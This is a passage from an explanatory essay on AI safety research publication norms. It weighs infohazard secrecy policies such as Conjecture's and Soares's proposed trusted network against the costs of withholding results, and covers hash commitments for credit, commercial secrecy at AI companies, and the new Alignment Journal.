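Funding for alignment was scarce, so Leahy and colleagues also decided to build commercial products under a separate brand. They promised not to train models beyond the state of the art for these products. Ben Pace, who had once advised them to publish so that others could judge their ideas, replied that products might be "the beginning of the end". He did not want safety researchers to add to the hype about AI or prove how profitable it could be.

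The policy did not protect against that because it covered only information about how to make AI more capable. A week later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which in Habryka's view sped up AI by attracting money and competitors. A company could have launched a product with the same effect without breaking any of Conjecture's rules.

In June 2023, critics reviewing Conjecture's output acknowledged that some of its research might be missing because of the policy. The company also keeps the policy on its website as a separate page, *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), but that does not show how strictly staff still follow it. Orthogonal, the agent-theory group where Leake leads research, linked to the policy in its April 2023 launch announcement, so at least one other group was still referring to it then.

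### Choosing a smaller audience

Hobbhahn and Chan proposed something lighter in 2023. Instead of treating publication as a yes-or-no decision, researchers would choose how far to spread each result. They described four steps, each of which takes more effort and reaches more people:

1. Send a private document to a few trusted researchers.
2. Post it on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum.
3. Put a paper on a public preprint server, where academics will take it seriously.
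4. Submit it to a conference.

They reasoned that most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small group of people working on similar topics, while wider publication mainly helps the field grow and researchers build careers. They therefore recommended starting with the private document if a result could advance capabilities a lot, and publishing widely if it couldn't. They thought further evidence for a known finding, such as one more example of a mechanism in a network, carried very little risk. They advised anyone unsure to ask a more senior researcher. People on a first project without a mentor didn't need to worry much, because they were very unlikely to discover anything dangerous.

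The steps are not fully separate. Nanda's work on grokking, in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after memorising its training examples, circulated widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral. Hobbhahn and Chan valued the forums because an unusually large share of their readers care about alignment. But Conjecture counted the forums as public, which is safer for a dangerous result because a single reader can pass it on.

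Researchers also can't learn everything they need to know by first showing their work privately to friends. If Anthropic had first shown the induction heads study only to alignment researchers, they might well have seen nothing alarming in it. The people who saw how to use it were designing rivals to the transformer, and a private trial would have left them out. Asking a trusted expert in model design could help, but that expert would then know the idea.

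Casper, one of the researchers whose opinions Hobbhahn and Chan collected, thought it is often better not to do work that is too risky to publish. If someone has to do it, he wanted it to be people who would not profit from the results. That would exclude staff who own shares in an AI company, even if they kept the work secret.

### A trusted network

Soares would have liked closed sharing on a much larger scale, across a large interpretability community. Its members would have promised not to use the results to advance capabilities until humanity understood intelligence well enough to do so wisely.

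Bushnaq wanted to start building something similar before anyone needed it. He suggested vetting people and having them sign confidentiality agreements. If that was too much, researchers could at least make it normal to ask for a legally non-binding promise of secrecy. He feared that if they waited until somebody had a dangerous insight, they would lose time making these arrangements when delay would do the most harm.

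In the 2023 discussion, someone asked how researchers could keep work private outside a single organisation, and whether anyone had tried it. An advocate of secrecy said they had no better idea than keeping results within one research group. They considered a private version of LessWrong, where authors would choose their readers and readers would agree not to use the work for capabilities without permission. They could not really picture it working, though, and thought invitation-only workshops seemed more practical.

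Soares's network would need to be large to be useful, but each new member would make it less secure. If each of 200 members independently had a 99% chance of keeping the network's secrets, there would be only a 13% chance that all of them did. At 99.9% each, it would be 82%. Conjecture relied mainly on reputation to enforce agreements with outsiders, and thought this was enough because alignment was such a small field. In a larger community, members are less likely to know each other, and a leaker has less to lose.

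The promise not to use results for capabilities would be even harder to check. Much interpretability research comes from companies that also train leading models, and their researchers can't set aside what they know when a colleague asks for advice. The network could exclude these companies, but it would lose many of the best people in the field. Otherwise, it would have to trust them to keep one team's knowledge out of another team's product.

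### People who kept ideas to themselves

Individuals can also withhold ideas without formal rules. The best-known case is Janus, whom Ngo praised for keeping quiet about what people now call chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before answering.

The method became very important, and reasoning models now do something similar without prompting. Since other people also found it, Janus's silence delayed it at most by the time between Janus's discovery and theirs, and by less if a pseudonymous forum post would have attracted little attention. The method also had the safety benefit that Marks pointed out, since people can monitor reasoning that they can read. An earlier start might have given researchers more time to learn how to monitor it, as well as bringing stronger models sooner.

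One commenter recommended that researchers in such cases leave the idea alone until somebody else publishes it, even if it has some use for safety, as long as there is other important alignment work to do. Waiting does little harm if somebody else is about to publish, and it saves the researcher's time if the idea is wrong. The rule works badly for an idea that nobody else is likely to have, because the researcher could wait for years. Soares would say that such ideas are also the ones that could speed up AGI the most.

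## What secrecy costs safety research

Keeping research private also keeps it from people who could have used it to make AI safer. Critics of secrecy think this loss outweighs the gain, because secrecy slows safety research more than capabilities research. Safety researchers are few, work in small groups scattered across many organisations, and depend on reading one another's work. In the critics' view, capabilities researchers, who are numerous, well funded and able to share results inside large companies, will soon rediscover most of what a safety team withholds.

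In *I Would Have Solved Alignment* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 307th argued that a government can stop everyone from developing AI, but researchers who withhold their own papers can only delay it slightly, because most of the field doesn't share their worry. Like Bushnaq, 307th thought that solving alignment would also teach people how to build AGI, so researchers who avoid everything relevant to capabilities will avoid the alignment work most likely to succeed.

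How much secrecy slows safety research depends largely on whether the group that rediscovers a withheld idea publishes it. Suppose 100 capabilities groups and 5 safety groups are close enough to the idea that each has a 2% chance of finding it in any given month. One of the capabilities groups will find it after about half a month on average, while the safety groups would need about ten months by themselves. If the capabilities group publishes, safety researchers can read the paper too, so secrecy has delayed both fields by only about half a month. Quick rediscovery therefore makes secrecy nearly useless, but it also limits the harm to safety research. Safety loses far more than capabilities only if the companies that rediscover the idea don't publish it, which is more likely now than it was before 2022.

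Cautious publication rules can also hold back safety research more than capabilities research, because they cover harmless results too. If one result in fifty would help capabilities and a team can't tell which, it may withhold all fifty. That keeps one useful result from capabilities researchers but may keep dozens from safety researchers.

### Criticism, newcomers and repeated mistakes

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Hobbhahn and Chan point out that people who expect to publish work harder to explain and check their findings. Other researchers can then find the mistakes that remain. A private group has only its own members to find them, and they tend to share the same assumptions.

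*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, cites a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system hides its real aims, with research on language in apes fifty years ago. The paper argues that a small, tight-knit set of authors who already expect dangerous AI may read too much into what models do. However, those authors had published their work, and publication doesn't bring in critics if everyone who reads a paper already agrees with it.

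Much of the field's isolation has causes other than secrecy. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they don't publish in the usual machine learning venues. They told him that everyone they want to talk to already works with them, that they don't know how to write such papers, and that they are too busy. Fear of speeding up AI was not among the common answers. Even if these researchers dropped all their secrecy rules, most academics would still not read their work.

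Secrecy makes things harder for newcomers. Researchers usually share private documents only with people already in the field, so newcomers can't read the latest work. They also can't easily prove themselves, because publishing is the most obvious way for an unknown person to get noticed. Alex Altair, who recently chose applicants for a research team called Dovetail, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on somebody he knows, since he has to vet a stranger.

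But the field is no longer short of people who want to join. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and it is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard. This makes the recruitment argument weaker than in 2023, although the growth happened while most of the field was publishing openly.

Established academics are a separate case. In a 2023 forum discussion, an academic with students at the University of Melbourne argued that his colleagues would publish many papers anyway, so it was better to interest them in interpretability than to leave them to capabilities research. He admitted that they would be drawn to dual-use topics, and that an influx of academics would weaken the forum's influence over what people publish. Another participant objected that seeking prestige from people who work on capabilities was "drinking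 from a poisoned well", because they would give most of it to research that helps them.

Secrecy could also damage public trust. Most American adults are confident that scientists act in the public interest, but researchers who bypass the usual scientific institutions can't count on the same confidence. One reader expected outsiders to assume the worst if the field suddenly stopped publishing. Another thought that published interpretability results might settle old disagreements about how hard alignment is. Settling them could help governments act, even if alignment turned out to be extremely hard, but only if governments could see the evidence.

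Developers also can't use a safety method they haven't seen. A research group can send its results privately to the leading companies, which loses less of the safety benefit than total secrecy does. This works best when only a few companies can build dangerous systems. It leaves out smaller developers and anyone the group doesn't trust, who may need the help most.

Finally, researchers who can't see each other's work repeat it. Some specialists in language processing already complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability reinvent existing methods because they ignore mainstream venues. In a closed field, even researchers who looked for earlier work wouldn't find it. Suppose ten groups each pick one of twenty promising ideas at random, and all ten fail. If they keep their results secret and each picks a different idea at random, about 37% of the new projects will repeat another group's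 failure. Failed alignment ideas are usually among the safest things to publish, so a field could avoid most of this waste by publishing them while keeping its dangerous successes private.

### Tools that improve because people use them

Soares's *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) asks researchers to go private once they learn enough to advance capabilities significantly. In a comment on it, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn thought that people who underestimate the harm of secrecy tend to imagine a single insight solving interpretability. If research worked that way, the harm might be bearable, because a small group could look for the insight in private.

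1a3orn expected much of the progress to come from software instead. Cars and guns became good through thousands of small changes, and so did PyTorch, a free library that many researchers use to build neural networks. Its users complained about faults, added options, rewrote parts and corrected single lines of documentation. 1a3orn imagined an interpretability package that every PyTorch user would also use. If only a trusted group had access to it, few people would find its faults and fewer would fix them.

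1a3orn acknowledged that such a package would probably speed up capabilities, but would accept six months of extra capabilities progress over five years in exchange for a world where everyone looks inside their models. That is a speed-up of about 10%. In the earlier example, where dangerous AI was five years away and safety needed ten more years, that speed-up would bring dangerous AI about five and a half months closer. To make up for this, the tools would have to shorten the remaining safety work by about 4.5%, or by about 9% on Gooen and Shovelain's stricter test.

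Good tools could plausibly do that if developers used them to look for dangerous behaviour. But 1a3orn described people looking inside their models to improve them. James Payor, who thought people overrated the benefits of publishing, described how this could go wrong when researchers come to understand their networks a little better. Somebody uses that understanding to design a better architecture or train a bigger model, and they end up with a new network more complicated than the old one. Payor wasn't satisfied with his own examples of this pattern, but he mentioned Hyena, which built on the induction heads work, as a case of published interpretability research inspiring new architectures.

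1a3orn's argument supports publishing tools much more strongly than publishing findings. A team could release its software, let thousands of people improve it, and still withhold a particular discovery made with it. 1a3orn acknowledged that interpretability probably needs both insights and tools, and the two may need different rules.

### People who never start

Worry about speeding up AI also holds back people who have no findings to keep secret. 307th described young people who decide against a doctorate in AI because they would have to publish a paper. Nanda often saw newcomers without mentors who were very stressed about the possible harm from their research.

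307th suggested some psychological reasons. People fear making the problem worse more than they hope to make it better. They also take a small chance of harm seriously but dismiss an equally small chance of benefit, so they find it plausible that a paper might speed up AI but far-fetched that it might make AI researchers care about safety.

One researcher replied that he decides what to publish case by case. He finds this "super annoying and stressful" and never learns whether he decided correctly, but still thinks it is far better than a blanket policy. His experience suggests that the worry persists even among people who know the field well. Beginners are fairly easy to reassure, since a more senior person can usually tell them that their project is harmless. A self-described very junior researcher thanked Hobbhahn and Chan's contributors for saying so.

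### The case for a few chosen readers

Defenders of secrecy reply that a researcher can reach the few most useful readers privately. Hobbhahn and Chan add that most people who work on machine learning don't care about alignment. A paper that goes viral therefore reaches many more people who might use it for capabilities, but few more who would use it for safety.

Payor applied this to Anthropic's research on transformer circuits, which includes the study of induction heads. He liked the work and was glad to have read it, but he expected that publishing it had been "pretty harmful". Someone answered that excellent papers draw good researchers into the subject, which could be hugely valuable. Payor replied that they also attract people who design new architectures. He preferred to recruit through workshops and informal conferences where the organisers choose whom to invite.

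A workshop is a good way to reach people the organisers already know about, but it will usually miss an unknown reader who has an idea the field needs. H3's designers were readers of this kind in capabilities research, and safety research presumably benefits from such readers sometimes too. Invitations also favour people who live near the organisers and have the right friends, which makes the shared assumptions that Transformer warns about more likely.

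Soares conceded more to the critics than Payor did. He acknowledged that sharing insights less widely has "real research costs." He also thought that anyone who wants AI researchers to keep their insights private should start with the direct capabilities research that companies and universities publish every week, long before interpretability.

One of Soares's readers objected that if restraint is voluntary, the people who go quiet or slow down will be those who take the danger most seriously. The most advanced systems will then come from people who like to share their work and believe that more capable models will be aligned by default.

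### How good the evidence is

Neither 307th nor Payor measured the asymmetry they argued about. 307th left readers to guess how much caution slows AI down, and Payor conceded that not much had happened yet in either direction. Their disagreement rests mostly on a few well-known cases.

Some of those cases suggest that withheld ideas don't stay private for long. Janus kept quiet about chain-of-thought prompting, for instance, and other people found it anyway. But such cases become known only after somebody else publishes the idea. If a team withheld an idea in 2021 and nobody has rediscovered it, outsiders still don't know it exists. The known cases therefore make rediscovery look faster, and secrecy less effective, than they are.

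The record on published work may also be a poor guide to the future. One reader of Soares's essay had doubted that interpretability would ever do much for capabilities, but reported a counterargument from a conversation with Habryka and others. As models get larger, each experiment costs more, so developers may start looking for ideas elsewhere, including in interpretability papers. H3 partly fits this argument, since the induction test let its designers compare layers very cheaply.

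Evidence about how much secrecy harms safety research is weaker still, because nobody has run MIRI's or Conjecture's private projects in public for comparison. Groups could help by recording, for each result they withhold, when somebody else published the same thing and which colleagues could have used it in the meantime.

### Credit for ideas that nobody sees

A record like that would also help with a problem that Jan Kulveit raised in the comments on *What just happened?* in 2026. In early 2023, his research group in Prague, ACS (Alignment of Complex Systems), held its first retreat and discussed why language models were bad at acting as agents and what to do about it. One idea was that models lacked a space to think in, like a person's pen and paper or whiteboard. Another was that they needed a "harness", software around the model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps.

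ACS saw these ideas as easy ways to advance capabilities, so it wrote nothing about them and kept working on the theory of agents made up of other agents. Kulveit says it got "~zero credit for steps not taken". The group might have grown and made its members rich or famous if it had pursued the ideas, but instead it had trouble keeping people and finding money. Its funding has improved since the start of 2026, and it is now growing reasonably fast, but he doesn't think this changes the point.

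It is hard to say how much ACS achieved by staying silent. Chain-of-thought prompting was already public by early 2023, and many people were soon building harnesses. If others were about to do the same things anyway, the group gave up a lot for very little delay.

Kulveit also thinks attention goes to the wrong people. Daniel Kokotajlo is widely admired for leaving OpenAI and warning about its conduct, while someone with the foresight never to join would have struggled to get noticed.

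One commenter replied that they could probably earn ten times as much in a capabilities job, but would much rather not die. Kulveit didn't think most people could keep up that attitude for years. In his experience, people's beliefs shift until the rewarding choice seems harmless or even helpful, and they rarely decide to do harm for money. If he is right, researchers who practise restraint in a field that gives them no credit for it will gradually leave or change their minds.

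Ngo answered that smaller communities can give this kind of credit, for example by noticing who turned down a job, and that they will achieve more in the long run if they do. He was writing mainly for people willing to make the sacrifice. Another commenter saw a practical difficulty in that anyone can claim not to have done something. He suggested that it might be easier to take credit away from people who do harm, much as a government taxes pollution.

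A third commenter proposed a way for researchers to prove that they had withheld an idea. They could post a hash of the idea, then reveal the idea once somebody else had published it. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a text. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the text, but anyone who later sees the text can repeat the calculation and confirm that it matches. Adding random characters to the text before hashing it would prevent people from testing guesses at a short idea until one matched.

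One person who had considered doing this said they hadn't because, to show that they had a good version of an idea, they would have had to write it up in detail and perhaps run experiments, which is a lot of work for something they didn't intend to pursue. Another person guessed that having an idea is only a small part of the difficulty of advancing capabilities. The reply was that this is true on average, because most ideas are bad, but false for someone who has the right ones.

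People could also cheat by posting hashes of many vague ideas. Someone who posts 100, each with a 5% chance of coming true, can expect to reveal about five impressive predictions and never mention the other 95. Funders could insist on seeing all of them in confidence, or limit people to a few a year. Even then, a hash shows only that someone had the idea by a certain date, not that they kept it secret or that publishing it would have made a difference. The method might work for awarding modest credit for a few well-developed ideas, but the money would arrive years after the group needed it.

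### Safety results that companies keep to themselves

Groups like ACS withhold ideas because they fear speeding up AI. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, which partly explain why Marks publishes less than he used to. He called publishing less "maybe a bad sign" about whether his work at Anthropic was well aimed.

Commercial secrecy does more damage to safety research than MIRI's kind does. When a company withholds an idea for commercial reasons, its own product teams can still use it but safety researchers elsewhere can't, whereas when MIRI withholds an idea, no developer gets it. The critics' asymmetry clearly holds for commercial secrecy, except that rival companies lose out too.

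A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched the company's research papers for anything unflattering, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances instead of rigour. Researchers who doubted they could publish a result had less reason to begin the project. A former researcher at the company also said OpenAI set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its dangers. Such screening distorts what outsiders know about AI and slows their work.

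Outsiders usually can't tell why a company has published little, and several reasons could apply at once. One critic noticed that Anthropic had a very large safety team but had released only about five safety papers so far that year, and suspected that it was putting the AI race first. Others suggested that the company might have too few people with enough context to approve borderline papers, and that some results would show attackers how to get around its safeguards. Chris Olah, a co-founder who led its interpretability research, had said that the company weighs each release's benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI.

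Marks suggested requiring AI companies to devote substantial computing power to research they make public. He called this one of his favourite proposals for coordinating a slowdown and more investment in safety. Chips used for this research would not be available to train stronger products, and researchers at smaller organisations would learn from experiments they could never afford to run.

The effect of such a rule would depend heavily on who chose the projects and by what standard. If a company chose them, it could fill its quota with results that no competitor wanted. If regulators insisted on useful results, some of those would help capabilities, and companies would have to publish the findings that Soares wants kept private. An outside panel could choose the projects, but its members would have to make the same difficult judgements about side effects as everyone else.

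### The Alignment Journal

Some researchers are trying to make publication more worthwhile. In 2026, the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal, began inviting selected authors to submit papers and planned to open submissions to everyone that October. It has eight senior editors, and its advisers include Christiano and Irving. A fund that pools money from several donors paid for its first year.

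The journal is meant to fix several of the problems with publishing in this field. Its founders want to pay reviewers, and hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, which would suit researchers who find even the fastest conferences too slow. A reviewer will write an abstract for each accepted paper, explaining who should read it and what its weaknesses are. According to *An alignment journal features and policies*, reviewers will be anonymous while they assess a paper, but the journal will normally publish their names if it accepts the paper, so that they get credit for the work. The founders also want more negative results, including refutations of published claims and attempts at a theory that failed for a reason the authors can explain. Such papers could prevent some of the repeated failures that secrecy makes more likely.

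However, the journal won't serve the whole field. Its editors favour theory and look for claims that would still matter if any particular model or dataset were deleted from the paper. They will decline most benchmarks and attacks on models, as well as interpretability papers that report findings about a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. They might well have declined the induction heads study. The sort of theory that MIRI chose to keep private would fit much better.

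The journal's editors will judge papers on whether they are correct, whether they improve understanding, and whether some alignment researchers should read them right away. The criteria don't include a paper's effect on capabilities. The founders plan an ethics review for demonstrable, immediate harms, but don't think an academic journal can reliably predict a paper's long-term effects. With few exceptions, authors must post their papers on a public preprint server before submitting them, so a dangerous result would usually be public before an editor saw it.
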